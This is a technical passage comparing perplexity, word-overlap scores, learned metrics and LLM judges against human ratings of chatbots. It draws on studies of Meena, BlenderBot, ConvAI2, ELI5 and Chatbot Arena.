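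This explanation is also hard to refute, because any reversal that the dictionary, decoder and references fail to explain can be attributed to different goals. It needs its own test, and the "i like" example suggests one. Model A's distribution is the true one, so it contains all the information needed to work out that "i like" has the highest expected F1. A scores 0.78 only because its decoder selects a likely reply. A decoder that selected the reply with the highest expected F1 would output "i like", raising A's score to B's 0.80 while leaving its perplexity at 1.44.

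Researchers could apply the same idea to real models that share a dictionary. For each turn, they would sample perhaps a hundred replies from a model, calculate each candidate's average F1 against the others, and output the candidate with the highest average. The candidates would have to include shortened versions of the replies, because otherwise the decoder could never output strings like "i like". If a reversal disappeared, it arose because ordinary decoding isn't designed to maximize F1. If it remained, the model with the better perplexity would have to be worse at estimating the probabilities that matter for F1, such as which common words a reply will contain and how long it will be.

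## Which score agrees with human judgement when they differ

When perplexity and overlap rank two models in opposite orders, researchers usually turn to human ratings. Some have concluded from these ratings that perplexity should be trusted, some that overlap should, and some that neither should. A direct test needs human ratings of two models that the scores rank in opposite orders. Such tests are rare, with three pairs from the ConvAI2 competition and one from ELI5. Most other evidence concerns only one kind of score.

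### Perplexity and the ratings of Meena

The best evidence that perplexity agrees with human judgement comes from Google's chatbot Meena. Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of it and asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" makes sense after "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks, so it isn't specific, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

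The question about specificity stops bland chatbots from scoring well. A dummy program that answered "I don't know" to questions and "ok" to statements made sense 70% of the time, compared with 62% for Microsoft's DialoGPT. But none of its replies was specific, so its SSA was only 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%.

The versions of Meena differed in size, type of Transformer and length of training. They used the same training conversations, 8,000-token dictionary and decoder, which drew 20 replies and kept the most probable one. Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each version about anything they liked. Perplexity explained 93% of the variation in SSA between versions, equivalent to a correlation of −0.96. In a second test, where every version replied to the same 1,477 short conversations, it explained 94%. Repeated tests of the best version differed by only one or two points, so the ratings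 were fairly stable.

With the dictionary and decoder fixed, perplexity predicted very well which version people would rate higher. The experiment doesn't show that overlap scores would have predicted this less well, because perplexity was the only automatic score that Adiwardana and colleagues used. Versions with more training might well have had better F1 too. All the versions were trained to predict human replies, so the relationship may not hold for models trained in other ways.

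Njifenjou and colleagues got a different result in a smaller comparison of French-speaking chatbots. They collected 140 spoken conversations and had three people rate each one for coherence, engagingness and humanness. The model with the lowest perplexity, GPT-fr at 10.82, was in the worst-rated group. In a published sample, it repeatedly tells its partner that it is a writer. A French version of BLOOM, a multilingual model, had a higher perplexity of 16.05 but the best ratings apart from those of the much larger BlenderBot.

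This is weak evidence against perplexity, since GPT-fr and BLOOM have different dictionaries. Among the four BLOOM models, the two with perplexities of 13 and 16 had clearly better ratings than the two with 24 and 29. BLEU also separated these two pairs.

### The same model with a different decoder

Perplexity can't explain any difference in ratings between two decoders for the same model, and such differences can be large. The best version of Meena had an SSA of 72%, and people talking to each other scored 86%. Adiwardana and colleagues changed the sampling settings, so that the model drew only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, and SSA rose to 74%. They then dealt with repetition, which had affected about a third of the conversations. A rule that discarded candidate replies with long stretches in common with earlier turns brought SSA to 79%. Together, these changes closed half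 of the gap between Meena and people without any further training. (The final version also filtered out offensive replies, which may have affected its rating.)

Even the original 72% depended on the decoder. In the test with fixed conversations, choosing the most probable of 20 sampled replies instead of using a single sample raised SSA by about 10 points. Choosing from 400 made the replies less sensible.

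Facebook's BlenderBot is an even clearer case. Roller and colleagues showed evaluators two complete conversations and asked which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time. The next table compares the 2.7-billion-parameter model with and without a minimum reply length.

| Minimum length (tokens) | Comparisons won against no minimum |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 40 | 82% |

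These were self-chats, in which the model plays both speakers. They are cheaper than conversations with people and usually lead to the same ranking. Here, conversations with people confirmed the effect. BlenderBot tied with Meena, 50% to 50%, when it had no minimum length, and won 75% to 25% with a minimum of 20 tokens.

Reply length affects overlap scores, but the length that scores highest isn't necessarily the one people prefer. The Dialogue Dodecathlon showed that F1 and ROUGE-L can even be highest at very different lengths.

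Roller and colleagues also tested retrieve-and-refine, in which a retrieval system picks a human-written reply and the generator uses it as extra input when writing its own. For the small BlenderBot, this slightly worsened average perplexity on four datasets, from 13.76 to 14.16. People who compared conversations still preferred retrieve-and-refine by a statistically significant margin, but only when neither system had a minimum reply length. With a 20-token minimum, its lead shrank to 56% against 44%, which was not significant. Retrieved replies probably helped mainly by making a terse chatbot less dull, and longer replies had much the same effect.

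A change of decoder can at least affect overlap scores. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) trained one Transformer on Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations based on interesting facts, and generated replies using greedy decoding and three settings of nucleus sampling. Six dialogue researchers rated the replies for overall quality from 1 to 5. Greedy decoding averaged 2.76, and the nucleus sampling settings averaged between 2.29 and 2.40.

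Yeh and colleagues later used BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L to score these four sets of replies and a fifth written by a person. Both scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human ratings, which for five items means that each ranking differed from the human one by a single swap of neighbours. Perplexity would have given the four decoders the same score. The test was easy, though, because the human replies had an average rating of 4.80, far above the rest.

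### People sided with ROUGE on ELI5

In the ELI5 comparison, people agreed with ROUGE that the language model was worse than the standard sequence-to-sequence model. Fan and colleagues showed crowdworkers two answers to the same question and asked which they preferred, taking readability and accuracy into account. They collected 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three people. The language model lost at least 91% of its comparisons with every other system, including the sequence-to-sequence model, which had much worse perplexity.

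The paper doesn't specify whether the rated language model was given the support document. Its sample answer and attention analysis both use the version with the document, so people probably rated that one. The choice makes no difference for perplexity and ROUGE-1, because both language models have better perplexity and worse ROUGE-1 than both standard sequence-to-sequence models. It does matter for ROUGE-L, where the language model without the document is slightly ahead. If people rated that version, their judgements matched ROUGE-1 but not ROUGE-L.

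ROUGE matched human judgement less closely for the extractive system, which copies sentences from the support document. The system's ROUGE-1 was almost five points below that of the standard sequence-to-sequence model, but people preferred its answers. The multi-task model, which had both the best perplexity and the best ROUGE-1, beat the extractive system in only 57% of comparisons. Fan and colleagues concluded that ROUGE distinguishes reasonably well between models of the same general design but can't compare a model that writes its own text with one that copies.

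In a sample of answers checked against the support documents, 40% of the extractive answers were judged accurate, but only 19% of the multi-task answers were judged fully accurate. More of the multi-task answers were relevant (84% versus 68%). Neither perplexity nor ROUGE measures accuracy directly.

ROUGE may also have agreed with readers only because both penalise repetition, and the language model's published sample is very repetitive. Krishna and colleagues' tests showed that ROUGE-L does not reliably detect irrelevant answers.

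Fan and colleagues found that their answer-completion test also agreed with human judgements, and that it separated the two kinds of model by a wider margin than ROUGE on complete answers did. A model that is finishing a human answer has less freedom in what to say, so equally good answers vary less.

### The ConvAI2 ratings

Six teams took part in ConvAI2's human evaluation. Paid workers chatted briefly with each system and answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" from 1 to 4. They also tried to pick the system's assigned character from two options. Dinan and colleagues report 100 evaluations per system.

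| System | Enjoyment (1–4) | Character identified | Unique replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.48 | 96% | 99% |
| Lost in Conversation | 3.11 | 90% | 86% |
| Hugging Face | 2.68 | 98% | 97% |
| Little Baby | 2.44 | 79% | 91% |
| Retrieval baseline | 2.44 | 76% | not listed |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 2.33 | 93% | 83% |
| Happy Minions | 1.92 | 46% | 53% |
| ADAPT Centre | 1.60 | 93% | 98% |

Lost in Conversation clearly won the human evaluation, although Hugging Face had led the field on every automatic score. This result is evidence against F1, which was 17.77 for Lost in Conversation and 19.5 for Hugging Face. We can't use it to judge perplexity, because the leaderboard lists no perplexity score for Lost in Conversation.

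F1 disagreed most with human judgement on ADAPT Centre, which ranked second on F1 but last in human ratings, well behind a retrieval baseline with an F1 of only 11.9. ADAPT Centre also repeated single words and word pairs more than any other team. The organisers noticed that several systems recited their character descriptions almost word for word, which makes a character easy to identify but a conversation less enjoyable. Across the six rated systems with an F1 score, the rank correlation between F1 and enjoyment is only 0.14 (calculated for this report).

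The organisers then tried to find out why Hugging Face had lost. Two of them reread a random sample of conversations without knowing which system had produced each one, and both preferred Lost in Conversation. They often complained in their notes that the Hugging Face model "asked too many questions." In its 100 conversations, it began a reply with a question word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, and people did so 12 times.

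Neither perplexity nor F1 is designed to detect this problem. A question may be a natural next turn but still be annoying if the model's previous turns were also questions, and the test history never includes those turns.

Four human-rated systems have both a perplexity and an F1 score, and the two scores rank three pairs of these systems in opposite orders. Adding the ELI5 pair gives four direct tests of which score agrees with human judgement.

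| Pair | Better perplexity | Better overlap score | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | Happy Minions | ADAPT Centre | Happy Minions |
| ConvAI2 | Mohd Shadab Alam | ADAPT Centre | Mohd Shadab Alam |
| ConvAI2 | Happy Minions | Mohd Shadab Alam | Mohd Shadab Alam |
| ELI5 | Language model | Standard sequence-to-sequence | Standard sequence-to-sequence |

Human judgement matched perplexity in two comparisons and overlap in the other two. Four comparisons is a tiny sample, and the three from ConvAI2 involve only three systems. Most of these results are unlikely to be due to chance in the ratings. If individual enjoyment ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of a difference between two systems would be about 0.14. The smallest of the three ConvAI2 gaps, 0.32 between Happy Minions and ADAPT Centre, is more than twice that.

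Which score agrees with human judgement probably depends on the system's particular fault. Overlap scores did not penalise ADAPT Centre's system for long, repetitive replies, and perplexity did not penalise an ELI5 model for repeating itself when it wrote whole answers.

### Correlations for individual replies

Arguments for trusting neither score often rely on an experiment with individual replies. Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from Ubuntu technical support. For each conversation, they collected five replies: one from a person, three from chatbots, and one picked at random from elsewhere in the test set. Volunteers from a computer science department rated all 100 replies per dataset from 1 to 5.

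The table gives two kinds of correlation between each score and the ratings. Spearman's correlation compares rankings, and Pearson's measures how closely the points fit a straight line.

| Score | Twitter: Spearman, Pearson | Ubuntu: Spearman, Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17, 0.13 | −0.03, 0.02 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36, 0.39 | 0.04, 0.06 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34, 0.14 | 0.09, 0.11 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34, 0.14 | 0.12, 0.11 |
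| ROUGE-L | 0.12, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.06 |

BLEU-2 has a weak but statistically significant correlation with the human ratings on Twitter, and none of the correlations on Ubuntu is significant. The raters agreed closely with one another. When Liu and colleagues split them into two random groups, the rank correlation between the groups' ratings was about 0.95 on both datasets.

BLEU-2's modest correlation with human ratings came partly from punctuation and very common words. When Liu and colleagues removed these, its Pearson correlation on Twitter fell from 0.39 to 0.13. BLEU also penalised differences in length that barely affected human ratings. Average BLEU-1 was 0.17 for replies close to the reference in length and 0.10 for the rest, while the average human ratings were 2.66 and 2.57.

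These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 100 replies. For BLEU-2's rank correlation, the 95% confidence intervals calculated for this report are roughly 0.18 to 0.52 on Twitter and −0.16 to 0.23 on Ubuntu. These intervals may be too narrow, because each conversation supplied five of the replies. The Ubuntu results rule out a strong correlation but not a weak one.

The experiment doesn't support perplexity either, because Liu and colleagues deliberately left it out. Two of the three chatbots were retrieval systems, which have no perplexity.

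A score that correlates weakly with human judgement on individual replies can still rank systems usefully, because much of the noise in single scores cancels out over thousands of replies. On the Topical-Chat data, BLEU-4's rank correlation with human judgement was 0.30 for individual replies but 0.90 for the five sources of replies. However, averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as F1's tendency to reward common words.

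### Why a strong correlation may not settle a close contest

Meena's 93% and the mixed results elsewhere are compatible, because a score can separate good models from bad ones even if it cannot rank similar ones. The Meena figure comes from versions that varied widely in size and training. Researchers choosing between two finished systems are usually comparing systems that differ much less.

The effect is easy to calculate. Set the variance of the ratings across all versions to 1, so that perplexity explains 0.93 and leaves 0.07 unexplained. Now take a group of models whose perplexities are only *k* times as spread out, and assume that the same straight line and the same scatter apply to them. Then

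R² within the group = 0.93k² / (0.93k² + 0.07)

R² falls from 0.93 to 0.35 with *k* = 1/5, and to 0.12 with *k* = 1/10. The relationship between perplexity and quality hasn't changed, but the rating differences it can explain are now small compared with those caused by other factors.

Under the same assumptions, and with normally distributed scatter, if two models' perplexities differ by one standard deviation of the original group, the chance that the model with better perplexity also has the better rating is over 99%. If they differ by a fifth of that, the chance is about 70%. When two scores rank a pair of models in opposite orders, the models are probably close on at least one of the scores, so either score could easily be wrong.

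In Roller and colleagues' tests, the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot won 56% of direct comparisons on engagingness with the 9.4-billion version, even though the larger model had a slightly better average perplexity (8.59 against 8.98). These two models, the largest versions of BlenderBot, used the same dictionary, so their perplexities can be compared. The smaller one also did better against Meena, winning 75% of comparisons while the larger one won 67%. However, the 2.7-billion model was more engaging than the 90-million-parameter version, as its much larger size would suggest.

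The ConvAI2 organisers, Dinan and colleagues, also thought that a model with random weights would do badly on every automatic score, and that training it on any of them would improve its human ratings. They did not know whether automatic scores could distinguish "relatively similar models", and had too few rated systems to find out.

As chatbots improve, overlap scores have the same problem. Yeh and colleagues suggest that word overlap can reliably catch poor replies full of irrelevant words but is less reliable when all the systems write sensible sentences. Their figures only partly support this. BLEU-4's rank correlation with human ratings of individual replies was 0.30 on Twitter conversations with fairly simple systems and 0.00 on Empathetic Dialogues with better ones, but it was also only 0.09 for the simple systems on Persona-Chat.

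People's preferences also depend on the question they are asked. When evaluators chose the speaker who sounded more human, BlenderBot trained with a penalty on overused phrases won 70% of comparisons with Meena, the best result of any version. When they chose the speaker they would rather talk to, it won 64%, and ordinary BlenderBot won 75%. An automatic score could therefore agree with people's answers to one question and disagree with their answers to the other, even for the same conversations.

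### Learned scores

Since neither perplexity nor overlap was reliable for individual replies, researchers began training networks to rate them. Many of these networks need no reference reply. Mehri and Eskenazi built a score called USR from several such networks. One estimates how natural the wording is, and others estimate whether the reply fits the conversation and uses the supplied fact. A separate language model computes the naturalness estimate from the chatbot's reply, so this estimate differs from the chatbot's perplexity on a human reply.

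Yeh and colleagues tested USR and other learned scores on data from several research groups. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings of individual replies. GRADE is a learned score that represents how the topics in a conversation are connected.

| Conversations | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | USR | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Persona-Chat | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
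| ConvAI2 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| DailyDialog | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Twitter | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The learned scores, USR and GRADE, agree with human ratings better than overlap scores do on most of these datasets. But on 40,000 replies to Twitter conversations, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L beat both, and on DailyDialog, USR has almost no correlation with the ratings. Yeh and colleagues found that USR and GRADE did well on data from their own developers. Both were trained on similar conversations, and their designers may have adjusted them to the quirks of that data.

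The scores agreed even less with human judgement on conversations with stronger chatbots. On individual replies from Meena and Mitsuku, an older prize-winning chatbot, USR and GRADE each had a correlation of only 0.12 with human ratings. The best learned score in that test reached 0.32.

### Human comparisons and language models as judges

Developers now commonly compare chatbots in pairs, much as Roller and colleagues did. Asking people which of two conversations is better avoids the problem that some give more generous marks than others. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, also have users vote between replies from two anonymous models.

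Detecting a small preference between two chatbots takes many human comparisons. Roller and colleagues used about 140 comparisons per pair for their self-chats. At that sample size, a preference has to reach about 58% before it differs significantly from an even split. Establishing a true preference of 56% with reasonable confidence takes more than 500 comparisons.

Large language models can give such verdicts much more cheaply. A developer shows a model the question and two answers, and asks which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons without ties, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

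They also found that when they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its original choice only 65% of the time, and otherwise mostly favoured the answer that came first. Padding an answer with reworded copies of its own points misled GPT-4 in 9% of cases and two weaker judges in 91%. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but it is still sensible to run each comparison in both orders and check whether answer length affects the result.

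A 2026 experiment shows how wording can influence a more recent model. Kang and colleagues gave simulated travellers private lists of preferences, such as outdoor seating, and had them plan trips with an assistant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked each preference a traveller expressed, counting about 0.9 per turn for real people and between 2.8 and 6.6 for simulators built on instruction-tuned models.

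Kang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the instruction-tuned models repeating the phrases on their lists, while base models tended to paraphrase them. A language model used as a judge may therefore be somewhat sensitive to exact words, as overlap scores are, even when it has no reference reply for comparison.

Pairwise preference tests, whether judged by people or models, also don't measure whether a chatbot reproduces the variety of human conversation. Kang and colleagues discuss an experiment in which judges compared a GPT model with a real person and took the model for the human 70% of the time. They point out that a program could win such contests by always giving the reply that seems most human, while real people give varied replies, some of which seem less typical.

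### What perplexity and overlap are still useful for

Perplexity suits projects that aim to predict what people will write. Simulated users, which developers use to train and test other chatbots, should write what a real user might write, including awkward or unhelpful replies. Kang and colleagues therefore treat perplexity on human turns as a direct measure of success. They combine it with MAUVE, which scores how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human ones, from 0 to 1. Base models had MAUVE scores between 0.95 and 0.97, while instruction-tuned models had substantially lower scores and worse perplexity.

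Even for simulators, perplexity doesn't measure every way a model can resemble people. Kang and colleagues compared the order in which people and models made requests, gave information and so on in conversations about booking hotels and restaurants. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B matched the human patterns slightly better than the base version did, although it is much worse at predicting human replies on other datasets.

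For ordinary chatbots, perplexity takes little compute and is still useful for following a training run or comparing models that share a vocabulary and a training objective, as the versions of Meena did. It is a poor way to choose between models with different post-training, and it can't help choose a decoding method.

Overlap scores are better suited to checking a fixed model's output. A sudden fall in F1 after a software update may mean that replies are cut off, empty or repetitive. Overlap is also more informative where the input largely determines the answer, as in a reply based on a supplied fact. In work on simulated users, Kang and colleagues cite a study that uses shared word sequences to check whether a simulator mentions everything the user is supposed to want. Word matching is better suited to this narrower check than to judging whether a reply is good.
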